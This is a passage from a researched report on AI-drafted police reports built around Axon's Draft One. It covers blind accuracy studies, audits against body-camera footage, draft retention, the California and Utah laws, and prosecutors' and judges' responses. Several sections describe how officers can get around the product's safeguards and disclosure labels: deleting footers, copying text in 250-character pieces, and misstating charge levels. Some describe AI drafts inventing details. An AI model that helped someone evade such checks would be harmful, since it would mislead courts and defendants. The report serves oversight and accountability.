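If Draft One made no difference to rated accuracy, a gap at least this large would still appear about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.038). But the reviewers rated six dimensions. If the tool affected none of them and the ratings were independent, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.038 or lower would be 1 − 0.962⁶, or about 21 per cent. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.008. The accuracy result does not meet that threshold.

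The result would deserve more weight if the researchers had named accuracy as their main outcome in advance. Adams is right that accuracy matters most in a police report, but its importance doesn't make a chance finding less likely.

The researchers also note that all six estimates favoured the reports without AI. If each estimate were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, all six would fall on the same side 2 times in 64, which gives their second p-value of 0.031. However, the same person rated a report on every dimension, and a reader who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on all of them, so the six results are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. With only 20 AI-drafted reports, a few bad ones could also have lowered every average.

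The reviewers also rated accuracy from the text alone, so they could judge only whether a report seemed accurate. A larger sample would not solve this problem. The Carnegie Mellon draft in which a victim refused transport would probably have scored well, because victims often do refuse. A true sentence might have scored badly if it was clumsily written. The ratings therefore don't show whether the AI-drafted reports contain more or fewer false statements than the others. To find out, someone would have to compare the same 80 reports with their recordings.

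#### What the reviewers approved

Reviewers approved about 22 per cent of the reports in each group and sent back the rest. That rate is close to the Oklahoma supervisor's and shows that they were not lenient. They rated the AI-drafted reports as less complete in a respect where a tool that works only from a transcript is bound to leave gaps. Even so, they approved them as often as the others. With perhaps 90 evaluations of AI-drafted reports, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but not a large one.

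The ACLU interprets the ratings as a sign that experienced managers recognise AI-drafted reports as a step backwards. This gives the managers too much credit. A sergeant who doubts a report's accuracy but approves it anyway protects nobody. Adams and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that departments need something other than supervisors' judgment to establish whether a report involved AI, and that supervisors need retraining in what makes a report good.

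On the RTI International podcast, Adams had suggested that a department interested in quality could measure whether its sergeants reject fewer reports during a pilot. His own experiment suggests that this would be a poor measure, because rejections stayed the same while rated accuracy may have fallen. A count of rejections also combines misspellings with wrong or missing facts. Adams said he had yet to see an officer get into trouble under cross-examination over a misspelled word, whereas factual errors and omissions often cause trouble.

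Manchester's supervisors told Boehme and colleagues that reports had become better and more complete, but they knew their department was testing an AI tool. The 92 outsiders did not know which reports had been written with one. The supervisors' expectations could explain why the two groups' judgments differed, though the supervisors could also compare an officer's new reports with her old ones.

### Axon's study of the same product

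A blind comparison by the vendor, Axon, had a more favourable result. In *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, 24 outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated 59 officer-only narratives and 59 Draft One narratives on a scale from 1 to 5. Draft One narratives scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97, p = 0.033) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75, p = 0.019). The two scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The experts did not rate accuracy, although Axon attributes the results partly to calibration that it says keeps the narratives "factual and reliable".

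*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper about an unnamed drafting system, gives the same scores. The matching figures leave little doubt that the system is Draft One. Nine of the eleven authors work for Axon, including the product manager, Spitzer-Williams. The paper describes a study of 113 pairs of reports, but Axon's longer account has only 59 reports of each kind, with two ratings for each report, so the 113 seems to count ratings. Two ratings of the same report provide less information than ratings of two different reports, so an analysis that treats them as independent will produce p-values that are too small.

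Here too, correcting for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold, to 0.01 for five dimensions, and neither of Axon's two gains meets it. Axon also took its narratives from customers' files instead of assigning officers to use the tool or not, so the officers who took up Draft One early may already have been better writers.

Axon concludes that Draft One's language is more accessible to all audiences, while Adams and colleagues found that the AI-drafted reports in their study were less readable. The studies used different reports and measures, so both could be right about their own samples.

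Another of Axon's measures shows why quality and accuracy need separate tests. The company counted the "very active" words that narratives used about suspects, such as "run" rather than "walk". Draft One used far fewer, which Axon presents as better support for the presumption of innocence. But if a suspect did run, an inaccurate report that he walked would score better on this measure than an accurate one.

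### How much a second reader can add

Suppose that, before review, 1,000 reports contain 50 material errors, meaning errors that could affect a charge, a bail decision or a defence. If officers catch 60 per cent of them (30) and supervisors catch 20 per cent of the remaining 20 (4), then 16 errors reach the prosecutor in reports that both an officer and a supervisor have approved.

Now suppose officers read less carefully because they know a sergeant will read the report next, and they catch only half the errors. They leave 25, supervisors catch 5, and 20 remain, the same number as if the officers had stayed careful and no sergeant had read anything. Supervisor review is worth having in this example, but a small drop in the officers' care is enough to cancel its benefit.

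Even 20 per cent may be too high. Errors missed by an officer who was at the scene tend to be plausible, and a sergeant who has only the text is less able to catch them than the officer was.

A department could measure how many errors its sergeants catch, instead of guessing, by planting realistic errors in copies of finished reports and mixing these with the sergeants' ordinary work. Suppose the sergeants caught 10 of 50 planted errors and also found 4 real ones. Their catch rate would be 20 per cent, which implies that the reports contained about 20 real errors. The estimate is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones, so absurd errors like the ones Axon plants would not work.

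### Audits against the recording

Sergeants usually review reports without the recording, but an accuracy audit gives it to the reviewer. Boulder's police chief, Stephen Redfearn, described such an audit to the COPS Office (2025). After piloting Draft One for a year, his department was giving it to all sworn personnel. He said the department would compare reports with body-camera footage every month, with a first-line supervisor checking that each report matched the footage. He wanted residents to know that someone was checking regularly.

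The monthly audits were still only planned, and Redfearn did not give a sample size, define an error or promise to publish the results. He also said he had seen no problems since the launch in January 2024, but Boulder was by then using the tool for everything, including a sexual assault case, and the audits had not begun. A department that has not compared its reports with the recordings is unlikely to see many problems.

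Before deploying the AI tool, Oklahoma City had officers compare its reports with their own. Detective Jason Lucas told the COPS Office that about half the time the AI version needed no changes, and otherwise officers had to add missing information. He did not mention any invented facts, which may mean there were none or that officers were looking mainly for omissions.

Lucas recommends training in which someone acts out a scene and the officer writes it up by hand before seeing the AI's version. The same exercise could be a good test of the AI's accuracy. The department would know what happened because it wrote the script, and it could include a silent hand movement or a denial of threats to check whether either appeared in the AI's draft.

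#### How many reports to check

A small audit will often find no serious errors even when they are fairly common. Suppose that 2 per cent of a department's reports contain a serious error. The chance that 30 randomly chosen reports are all free of serious errors is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, so an audit of 30 reports has only about a 45 per cent chance of finding one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the department would have to check 149 reports.

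An audit that finds no serious errors in 30 reports is only weak evidence that a department's reports are accurate. A department with serious errors in more than 9 per cent of its reports would still pass such an audit about one time in 20.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If she misses half, she needs 299 reports for the same 95 per cent chance. To learn whether the software has made reports less accurate, the department must audit both AI-drafted reports and a similar sample that officers wrote unaided. EFF found that Draft One's draft disappears when the officer closes the window, so an auditor who discovers a false sentence may be unable to tell whether the software or the officer introduced it.

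If the average recording lasts 25 minutes, playing 149 of them takes about 62 hours. A large department can spare the staff time, but 93 per cent of American agencies have fewer than 100 sworn officers, according to the National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026). A small agency could check 30 reports a month and combine the results, passing 149 in five months. This would work only if the software and officers' habits did not change much in the meantime. The agency could also share an audit with neighbouring agencies. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a federal evaluation programme, so that agencies would not each have to work alone.

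#### How many departments audit

Researchers studying seven pilot agencies in 2025 found that none had scheduled audits or continuing training. Seven agencies are too few to represent the country, but they were testing a new tool, which is when an audit would be most useful.

The National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, has published figures that look broader. Its web page *AI is already in your department* states that 61 per cent had a person or committee in charge of AI governance and that 44 per cent had given no one AI-specific training. It adds that fewer had defined what happens when an AI output is wrong, but gives no number.

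These figures come from an invitation-only meeting in San Francisco in April 2026, which Microsoft hosted and helped to fund, according to the National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026). Thirteen agencies attended, most from the West Coast. The percentages do not fit 13 answers, since 5 of 13 is 38 per cent and 6 of 13 is 46 per cent. They would fit 18 answers, with 11 people reporting a governance lead and 8 reporting no training, so some agencies may have answered more than once.

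The web page also gives a figure of 32 per cent for agencies testing or evaluating AI tools, but this comes from a separate poll of 217 people at a conference on police accreditation. Only 38 per cent of those polled said they currently used AI, whereas 83 per cent of the agencies at the San Francisco meeting had formally deployed at least one tool. With such different samples, none of these numbers is a national estimate. The people in San Francisco had presumably accepted the invitation because they were interested in AI, so the figure of 44 per cent without training may understate the figure for police forces in general.

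Based on research into office managers, the same report warns that AI could increase how much work supervisors have to review, and that most supervisors are not equipped for it. For police reports, the effect would depend on whether officers write more reports or only longer ones. The Oklahoma supervisor with 75 reports a day would struggle with either.

### Software as the auditor

Because people take a long time to review footage, some departments and researchers are using software to do it. The National Policing Institute has analysed thousands of body-camera videos with AI and found that 93 per cent of officers' contacts in one project met or exceeded performance standards. It reports that the software's scores agree closely with those of human raters, though it also offers such analysis as a service. On The Jeff-alytics Podcast, Adams discussed a related project that uses footage to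 give officers feedback on how they communicate.

These projects assess officers' behavior, not the accuracy of their reports, but similar software could compare a report with its recording. It would be most useful if it did not share the drafting tool's weaknesses. If both programs use the same speech recognition and both drop the "no" in "no threats", the audit will miss the error.

Abrams and Choi's software works from the written narrative instead. They used the lawyers' judgments to train a language model to classify whether a stop had legal grounds, and its answers matched the lawyers' 90.1 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive given that a program that called every stop lawful would match them about 80 per cent of the time. But the model did better than law students, and on the half of cases where it was most confident, the match rate rose to 98.7 per cent. A city could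 use the model for the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to lawyers, who had been able to review fewer than 4 per cent of stops.

Abrams and Choi applied the model to all of the city's roughly one million recorded stops. They estimated that stops of Black suspects were 1 percentage point more likely to be unlawful than stops of white suspects. They also estimated that replacing the worst half of officers with average ones would reduce unlawful stops by only 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that the problem is not confined to a few officers. Human reviewers working from small samples could not easily have found this.

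However, the model judges only the officer's account of the stop. It can count a lawful stop as unlawful because the officer described it carelessly, or an unlawful stop as lawful because he invented a bulge in a waistband. The lawyers also worked from the narratives, so the model's high agreement with them does not show what happened on the street. Abrams and Choi suggest that text from tools such as Draft One could one day serve as input for models like theirs. If a drafting tool added a plausible detail that nobody had seen, and the officer signed the report without noticing, the auditing model could count an unlawful stop as lawful.

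## Labels, saved drafts and audit trails

Whether an auditor or a defence lawyer can trace a false sentence to the officer or to the software depends on what the department kept. A department that claims to log its use of AI may keep any of four records, and they answer different questions:

- A **disclosure label** is a notice on the report that AI helped to write it. It gives the reader a reason to ask further questions, but it doesn't show which sentences came from the software. The same label can appear on a report that AI drafted from start to finish and on one where it supplied a paragraph.
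- A **usage log** is an audit trail without the AI's text. It identifies the user and the recording, and it can expose a report with a missing label.
- A **saved first draft** shows what the software wrote. By comparing it with the signed report, a reader can see which sentences the officer kept, cut or added, but not who made each change or when.
- An **edit history** lists every change with its author and time. It could show, for example, that a sergeant altered a sentence the next day. It would not show whether anyone played the recording first.

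### What EFF found in Draft One's records

In spring 2025 EFF sent public records requests to dozens of agencies it believed were using Draft One, asking for reports, logs, settings, contracts, training materials and emails with Axon. Some agencies answered openly, while others quoted high fees or claimed exemptions. EFF published its findings in July, drawing on these records and Axon's manuals.

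Axon's software logged when an officer requested a Draft One report, when the officer signed a statement that they had reviewed it, and when someone changed the settings. A log from Bishop, California, shows that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement on 6 February 2025, but it contains nothing about the draft's content. Axon kept neither the first draft nor any later version, so when a report stated that a suspect made "a threatening gesture", to use EFF's example, no record showed whether the officer had added the gesture or the AI had inferred it from the audio.

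Many agencies could not identify which reports involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires officers to leave a disclosure at the end of the narrative, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from between December 2024 and March 2025. A sergeant in Frederick, Colorado, noted that the department could isolate its AI-drafted reports until it turned off the automatic disclosure.

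A label is useful even if no reader notices it, because it lets a department find the reports it needs for an accuracy audit. Palm Beach County's reports would be a limited sample, though, since the sheriff allows Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge.

Axon could identify AI-drafted reports more easily than its customers could. When a reporter asked the Frederick police department for its AI-drafted reports in August 2024, an Axon representative first told the department that no filter for them existed. The company then exported a list from its own internal tracking.

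EFF found no way for a department to list all the officers who had used Draft One, but this criticism was already becoming outdated when EFF published it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), dated 14 May, includes a new report on Draft One usage. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an administrator can now run this report for all users at once. But when officers paste their text into another company's records system, Axon's log identifies the recording and not the report, so someone still has to match the two.

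Reviewers can also use the log to detect some kinds of misuse. Each request includes the incident type, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. If a department blocks Draft One for felonies and an officer calls a felony a misdemeanour to get a draft, the log shows the level she entered. A reviewer can also see how much time passed between the request and the signature. An officer who signed two minutes after requesting an 800-word draft can hardly have checked it against a 25-minute recording. A gap of an hour wouldn't prove that she checked it, since she may have spent the time on another call.

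Axon's evidence system also logs when a user opens a recording, which might help show whether the officer went back to it. Some officers may be unable to watch the footage, because when an administrator creates a new role, the default settings let people in that role use transcripts, and so Draft One, but not view recordings.

### Why Axon discarded the drafts

At a roundtable that Axon filmed, its senior product manager for generative AI explained why the company did not store the original draft. According to EFF's transcript, he said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. He presumably meant discovery, the duty to hand records to the defence. He also told departments that they need not worry about extra copies circulating. That is a more respectable reason, since drafts of police reports can contain errors and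 private information.

Another Axon executive argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author, whereas Draft One involves two parties, so the text Axon supplies and the officer's edited version should count as two records. EFF has the better argument. A lawyer can ask an officer why she wrote a sentence and then changed it but cannot question the software, so without the original draft nobody can establish what the software contributed.

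Saved drafts would also let departments test claims about accuracy. Detective Jason Lucas of Oklahoma City told the COPS Office that everything in an AI-drafted report "was heard". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the state's bill on AI-drafted reports, disputes this and gives an example from medicine. A healthcare worker had testified that an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. Comparing saved drafts with recordings would show how often police software similarly invents details.

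Saving drafts takes little storage. Draft One's longest setting produces 600 to 800 words, or roughly 5,000 characters, so 100,000 drafts would take up about half a gigabyte. Finding the drafts and handing them over would take staff time, which is closer to the burden Axon's product manager had in mind.

### What California's law requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. The law, now *Penal Code section 13663*, requires each law enforcement agency to have a policy on AI-drafted reports. Under that policy, a report must name each AI program used to write it and prominently display a prescribed sentence disclosing that AI wrote all or part of the text. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

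The agency must also keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify the person who used AI and any video or audio footage that was used to write the report.

Several summaries of California's SB 524 describe a stricter law than the one enacted. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's note to its clients, wrongly tells agencies to keep all drafts and log who made edits. KVPR (2025), a public radio station, and Police1 both reported that the label must appear on every page. These requirements match earlier versions of the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as introduced in February, required agencies to keep every draft and a record of all changes and who made them. The enacted law requires them to keep only the first draft, which it defines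 as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It also allows the label to appear within the body of the report instead of on each page. An agency may keep more than this, but a defence lawyer who asks for an edit history may find that the law does not require one.

The narrower version addresses some of the police's objections. The Peace Officers Research Association of California complained about the cost of retaining all drafts. It also feared that officers would break the law by using a spell-checker, and that defence lawyers would treat the label as a sign of unreliability even if AI had only corrected the grammar. The enacted definition covers tools that draft a narrative from camera footage or from an officer's dictated report, so ordinary spell-checkers seem to fall outside it. The fear about labels is harder to dismiss, because a label doesn't show how much of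 the report AI wrote. A saved draft can help the officer if it shows that she rewrote most of the text.

#### The draft is not the officer's statement

Under the law, an AI draft does not count as an officer's statement, though the signed report does. Suppose a draft says that a man threatened his neighbour, and the officer corrects it to say that he did not. Without this rule, a defence lawyer might present the draft as the officer's first account and the correction as a change of story, which would give officers a reason not to correct drafts. The rule removes much of that risk, but nothing in the text stops a lawyer from using the draft to show the software's errors.

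#### What vendors may do with the data

A vendor may not share, sell or otherwise use the information an agency provides, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. The Assembly committee proposed these limits because it feared that vendors might one day use body-camera recordings to train face recognition or other surveillance tools. It had no evidence that report-writing companies were doing so. Axon and Truleo told customers that they restricted such uses unless a department opted in.

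The enacted law also lets vendors access the data for "troubleshooting, bias mitigation, accuracy improvement, or system refinement", an exception that was not in the committee's proposal. Developers need examples of errors to correct them, but "system refinement" is broad enough that a vendor might argue it covers training a new model. When EFF welcomed the law, it described the ban on selling and sharing but did not mention this exception.

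#### Weak points in the law

The section sets no penalty and doesn't say what should happen to a report that lacks a label. It requires agencies to identify the footage but not to keep it, so other rules determine how long they keep it. If an agency has deleted the footage, a lawyer can see that the software wrote a sentence but can't check whether anyone said it.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether agencies comply. The law does not require agencies to publish anything about their use of AI, and California exempts police narratives from public disclosure. A judge or defence lawyer may see a saved draft, but researchers and journalists probably won't. They could instead request a department's Draft One settings, as EFF did in Campbell, California, and check whether draft retention is on.

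### Utah's shorter law

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 7 May 2025, five months before California's governor signed his state's bill, though some press coverage called California the first state to require disclosure. The Utah law requires a disclaimer on any report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly by generative AI. The author must certify that they have read the document and reviewed it for accuracy. Each agency must also have a policy that tells employees which AI tools they may use and for what tasks.

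Utah's law does not require agencies to name the program on the report, log its use or keep any draft. A reader therefore learns that AI was involved and that the officer claims to have checked the report, but may have no way to find out what the AI originally wrote. The law is broader than California's in one respect, because it covers any generative AI and any law enforcement record, including a report based on an officer's typed notes.

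In 2026 Stephanie Pitcher, the state senator behind that law, tried to make departments' choices public. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish their AI policies online and review them every year. For each tool, the policy would have listed the available safeguards, such as planted errors, minimum editing and limits on types of crime, and stated whether the department required each one, left it off or let officers switch it off. Residents of Heber City or Summit County could then have compared their police's AI policy with those of neighbouring departments without filing a records request.

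The bill would not have blocked the use of evidence if an agency failed to comply. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), it passed the state Senate 28–0, but the House struck its enacting clause on 6 March 2026, which killed it. In its review of 2025, EFF counted Utah and California as the two states that passed laws on AI-drafted reports that year.

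### What Axon has changed since

The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored Senate Bill 524, told legislators that Draft One could already do everything the bill required. EFF correctly said that it could not, because the product did not retain drafts. Axon's guide from May 2025 has no section on retaining drafts, while the 2026 edition describes a retention feature scheduled for December 2025 and meant to support new legislation.

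Axon's feature saves the text the software produced, before the officer inserts it into her report and edits it. It does not save the edited versions. An administrator can download the saved text as a plain text file marked as AI-generated. Some departments plant absurd errors in drafts, and Axon omits these from the saved copy so that defence lawyers won't mistake them for hallucinations.

The feature is off by default, so California departments have to switch it on. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. Axon also restricts the feature to American agencies, so the Australian police who tried Draft One on a past case could not use it.

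Some of the other settings could put a California department in breach of the law even with retention on:

- **Deletion with the footage.** A department can have Axon delete each draft along with its recordings. Suppose it keeps footage for two years and reports for ten. The drafts would disappear eight years too early. Axon's guide tells departments in this position not to enable the setting.
- **Partial sealing.** If a department redacts a narrative while partly sealing an incident, Axon's records system deletes the whole original draft. A department that needs the draft has to download it first.
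- **The default footer.** Draft One can add its standard acknowledgement to the end of a report, but that text does not include the sentence that California prescribes. It also describes the report as an accurate representation of the officer's recollection, whereas California requires her to verify that the facts are true. A department needs to write its own text for both the footer and the signature.

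It is also unclear which draft counts as the first when an officer discards a poor one, adds some details and generates another. California's definition seems to refer to the discarded draft, but Axon describes the original as the version an officer reviews before inserting it into her report. Axon's guide does not say whether the software saves discarded drafts. Keeping every generated version would settle the question at little cost, and would also show whether the software produces a different account from the same audio each time.

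### One disputed sentence under three sets of rules

Suppose a report supporting an assault charge says that the suspect "made a threatening gesture". The camera was pointing elsewhere, and nobody on the recording mentions a gesture. The officer used Draft One and no longer remembers whether she wrote the sentence. The defence lawyer wants to know whether she saw a gesture or failed to remove one the software invented.

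The table shows what the lawyer could reconstruct if the department kept only a usage log, if it did only what Utah's law requires, and if it followed California's law using Draft One with retention switched on. It assumes the lawyer can obtain whatever the department has. In practice, a Utah department with Draft One would also have Axon's log.

| What the lawyer wants to know | Usage log only | Utah | California |
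|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI help to write the report? | Yes, but only if someone thinks to check the log | Yes, from the disclaimer | Yes, from the label |
| Which program and which recording? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Was the gesture in the AI's first draft? | No record | No record | Yes, from the saved draft |
| Who changed the sentence, and when? | No record | No record | No record required |
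| If the gesture was in the draft, did the officer supply it? | No record of the draft | No record of the draft | Sometimes |

In California the lawyer would compare the saved draft with the signed report. If the draft doesn't mention the gesture, someone added it later. The officer most likely did, and the lawyer can ask her what she saw. A supervisor could also have added it, and the department may be unable to rule this out because the law doesn't require an edit history.

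If the gesture is in the draft, the software may have inferred it from raised voices, or the officer may have told the software about it. Before Draft One generates a narrative, she can type or dictate extra details, which the software works into the text. Axon doesn't store those details, and its log shows only whether she gave any. If she gave none, the software almost certainly added the gesture itself. Otherwise, the lawyer cannot tell whether the details she gave included the gesture.

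EFF wrote that a saved first draft would let judges and lawyers readily see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. With Draft One, it would let them identify only the changes made after the draft appeared. Axon should therefore keep the officer's notes with the draft. The notes would also preserve the independent account that Adams wanted officers to give before they see any AI text. At present, an officer can follow Adams's advice within Draft One and have no record of her account.

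### AI text without a label

California's and Utah's labels depend largely on the officer, who can remove them or never add them. In Draft One, an officer can delete the automatic footer before copying the text or submitting the report. She can also copy up to half the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks her to sign anything. From a 2,500-character draft, she could copy five pieces totaling 1,250 characters, enough for the most important part of many reports. Once pasted into another company's records system, this text looks like any other. Axon also told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers get around its safeguards against submitting unread drafts at least three times.

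The log still shows that the officer requested a draft, so departments can easily find missing labels. Once a month, a clerk could list every recording on which someone used Draft One, find the matching reports, and check each for the label. Some reports will lack a label for an innocent reason, such as an officer discarding the draft and writing the report herself. An innocent explanation is less likely when an officer repeatedly requests drafts but never labels a report. If the department also saves first drafts, the clerk can check whether unlabeled reports contain passages copied from them.

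This does not work when an officer uses a public chatbot, as the federal agent in Chicago did. The department then has no log, and the only saved draft may be in the officer's private account. Adams's blind experiment suggests that a supervisor is unlikely to notice that the officer used a chatbot.

California's law may not cover an officer who types her notes into a chatbot, because its definition mentions only two kinds of input, camera footage and dictated reports. A court might read the definition more generously, but an officer could reasonably believe she had no duty to disclose. Utah's broader definition does cover her report, although the state still depends on her to add the disclaimer. California's law also applies only to state and local agencies, so it would not cover a federal agent.

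California's legislators narrowed the definition to particular products, which may leave out the chatbot use that is hardest to trace. They could cover that use without including spell-checkers by requiring disclosure whenever generative AI composes sentences of the narrative, whatever material the officer gave it.

### Hidden instructions and changing versions

A saved draft shows what the software wrote but not why. The text depends partly on the vendor's secret instructions and the language model. The list of events that Axon says it logs includes the user, the recordings, the type of incident and whether the officer added details, but not the instructions or the version of the model.

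California requires a report to name the program, but a program can change without changing its name. Axon's Draft One launched on GPT-4 Turbo, and the label "Draft One" would not show whether Axon had since switched to another model. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of its guide, Axon also added suggestions that prompt the officer for missing details, so the same officer with the same recording might now get a different draft.

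A record of which software version produced each draft matters most when someone discovers a recurring fault. Suppose an update in March made the software more likely to drop the word "no" from a denial, and Axon corrected it in May. A department with that record could recheck only the reports drafted with the faulty version. Without it, the department would have to recheck every AI-drafted report or rely on Axon to identify the affected ones. A defence lawyer who wanted to test the software on her client's recording would have a similar problem, because the version available to her might not be the one that produced the draft.

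Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their instructions secret, since a competitor could copy them. But a vendor could put a version number on each draft without revealing the instructions, and save the matching instructions in case a court orders their release. Either state could amend its law to require this.

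## Prosecutors and courts as a check

A police department chooses its own software, but a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges based on the reports. If the prosecutor refuses AI-drafted reports, the department can't use the software in any case it hopes to take to court. A prosecutor can do this with a single memo, without waiting for a legislature to pass a law or a suitable case to reach an appellate court. Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, expected prosecutors to set the rules before courts did. He urged chiefs to meet with their prosecutors before buying anything, Police1 reported.

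### King County's refusal

On 25 September 2024, Daniel Clark, a chief deputy prosecutor in King County, Washington, told police in the Seattle area that his office would not accept any narrative produced with the help of AI. GeekWire obtained his memo through a records request and published it in full.

Clark objected to public chatbots mainly because they take in confidential information that police must protect by law. He accepted that Draft One met the federal security rules, but rejected it because Axon kept neither the draft nor a record of the officer's corrections, and the product did not track its own error rate. He also expected busy officers to miss small errors. While discussing Draft One, he cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. He did not say outright which program had written that report, or how many reports his office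 had examined.

He was especially worried that the officer would swear in court that her report was accurate, and the defence would prove her wrong. She would then blame the software, but without a saved draft she could not show that she had made an honest mistake rather than lied.

Axon replied with its usual assurances about calibration and officer review, which did not address Clark's complaints about missing drafts and unknown error rates. Axon has since added an option to keep drafts, which would resolve the complaint about missing drafts if a department turned it on.

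The policy still appears to be in force. A spokesman for the office restated it in 2025, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. Police1 cited it in October 2026 without mentioning any change.

Refusing AI-assisted reports only works if prosecutors know that an officer used AI. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a complaint that a Seattle police sergeant had used ChatGPT and other tools to help write internal reports. The sergeant admitted using AI but denied entering sensitive information. Adams's blind experiment suggests that prosecutors could rarely tell from the text alone whether AI had been used. King County's policy may therefore be better at keeping out reports written with Draft One, which leaves a log, than those written with a chatbot on an officer's phone.

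An investigation in England shows how serious hidden AI use could be. A Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly telling a chatbot to write case papers in ways intended to influence charging decisions. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, reports that several rape convictions are under review, though nobody has been charged. If the allegations are true, neither prosecutors nor courts noticed the problem before those convictions. Police forces in England and Wales have since been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

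### Connecticut's moratorium

In 2026 Connecticut's top prosecutor, Chief State's Attorney Patrick Griffin, imposed a statewide moratorium on using AI to draft criminal reports. The state's police chiefs' association and the State Police supported it, according to Mahony in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*. The pause was meant to allow time to test the software, identify its flaws and write rules.

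Griffin argued that a report depends on what an officer sees, smells, fears and infers, as well as what she hears. He said that with the current technology, officers would be "swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard". Capt. Ryan Maynard, who had studied the options for the State Police, was more confident that software working only from the camera's audio would not fill in gaps. The reversed threat in the Australian test is a reason to doubt that using only the audio makes a draft reliable.

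The pause had little effect on Connecticut's police. The association's president believed that fewer than five departments had explored AI report writing. One of them, New Haven, was testing Draft One on low-priority calls without an arrest, and reports on those calls may fall outside a moratorium on criminal reports.

Mahony writes that the moratorium also made a bill from the state's public defenders moot. The bill would have required labels, an officer's signature vouching for every page, and retention of all drafts, and it would have limited vendors' ability to sell the reports. The moratorium is stricter than the bill while it lasts, but the defenders may end up worse off because Griffin could lift the moratorium without any of the bill's protections becoming law. Police1 gave no end date when it described the moratorium in October 2026.

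### Conditions short of refusal

Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded elected prosecutors, advises district attorneys in *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025) to find out whether local police use AI to draft reports, and then either decline those reports or set safeguards for their use. The guidance also calls for independent accuracy tests, including tests on the populations most affected, before police hand drafting over to AI.

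Some prosecutors rely on informal agreements. Mary Moriarty, the county attorney in Hennepin County, Minnesota, told Green that she had raised her concerns with the police and that they had assured her they would not use AI for these reports.

Prosecutors could also limit AI use to misdemeanours or minor incidents. Most known limits of this kind, such as the Palm Beach County sheriff's, come from police departments and Axon's default settings, not from prosecutors.

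Allowing AI-drafted reports only in misdemeanours limits the harm a mistake can do to a defendant, but minor cases also get the least scrutiny. Andrew Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, expects AI drafts to matter especially in misdemeanours and low-level felonies, where there is little further investigation and grand juries play little part. The officer's account may be nearly all the prosecutor has. A prosecutor who allows AI only in minor cases should therefore check some of those reports against the footage.

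### Two orders in Arizona

In late 2026 a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, issued two orders that show how a judge might treat an AI-drafted report at a first hearing.

The first concerned a driver whom a state trooper stopped on 29 October, allegedly for travelling at over 100 mph. The trooper's narrative described a smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes, open containers and signs of impairment on an eye-movement test. It ended with a notice that Truleo's AI had helped generate the report and that all the facts came from the officer's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the driver. He wrote that he could not determine probable cause because the officer's original account was missing and he could not tell what the AI had contributed, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*.

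Fenzel said the case could still go forward despite the release, according to Pereira and Watts in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*. The driver later missed his arraignment and continued to face the charges, according to Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*.

Arizona's state police require troopers to check each draft against the footage and a supervisor to then review it. Even if both did, Fenzel had no original account to compare with the narrative. California's rule on keeping first drafts would not have given him one either. Attaching the trooper's own account to the report would have answered his question more directly.

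One could reasonably argue that Fenzel asked for too much. Probable cause is a low standard, officers have long used templates, and an officer who signs a statement is responsible for its facts whether she typed, dictated or edited it. But a judge at a first hearing usually has only the paperwork, and here the paperwork left its authorship unclear.

The second order followed a domestic disturbance in Gilbert on 12 November, which an officer had written up using Draft One. Fenzel found no probable cause for felony assault because the narrative did not show that the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury. A report written without AI could have failed for the same reason. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed.

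Neither order binds other judges. Gilbert police told ABC15 that they knew of no other commissioner in the county raising these concerns. Both orders also depended on a label disclosing AI use. If the officers had left the labels off, Fenzel would probably have had no reason to ask about AI. His approach could therefore discourage disclosure unless departments also check their logs for missing labels.

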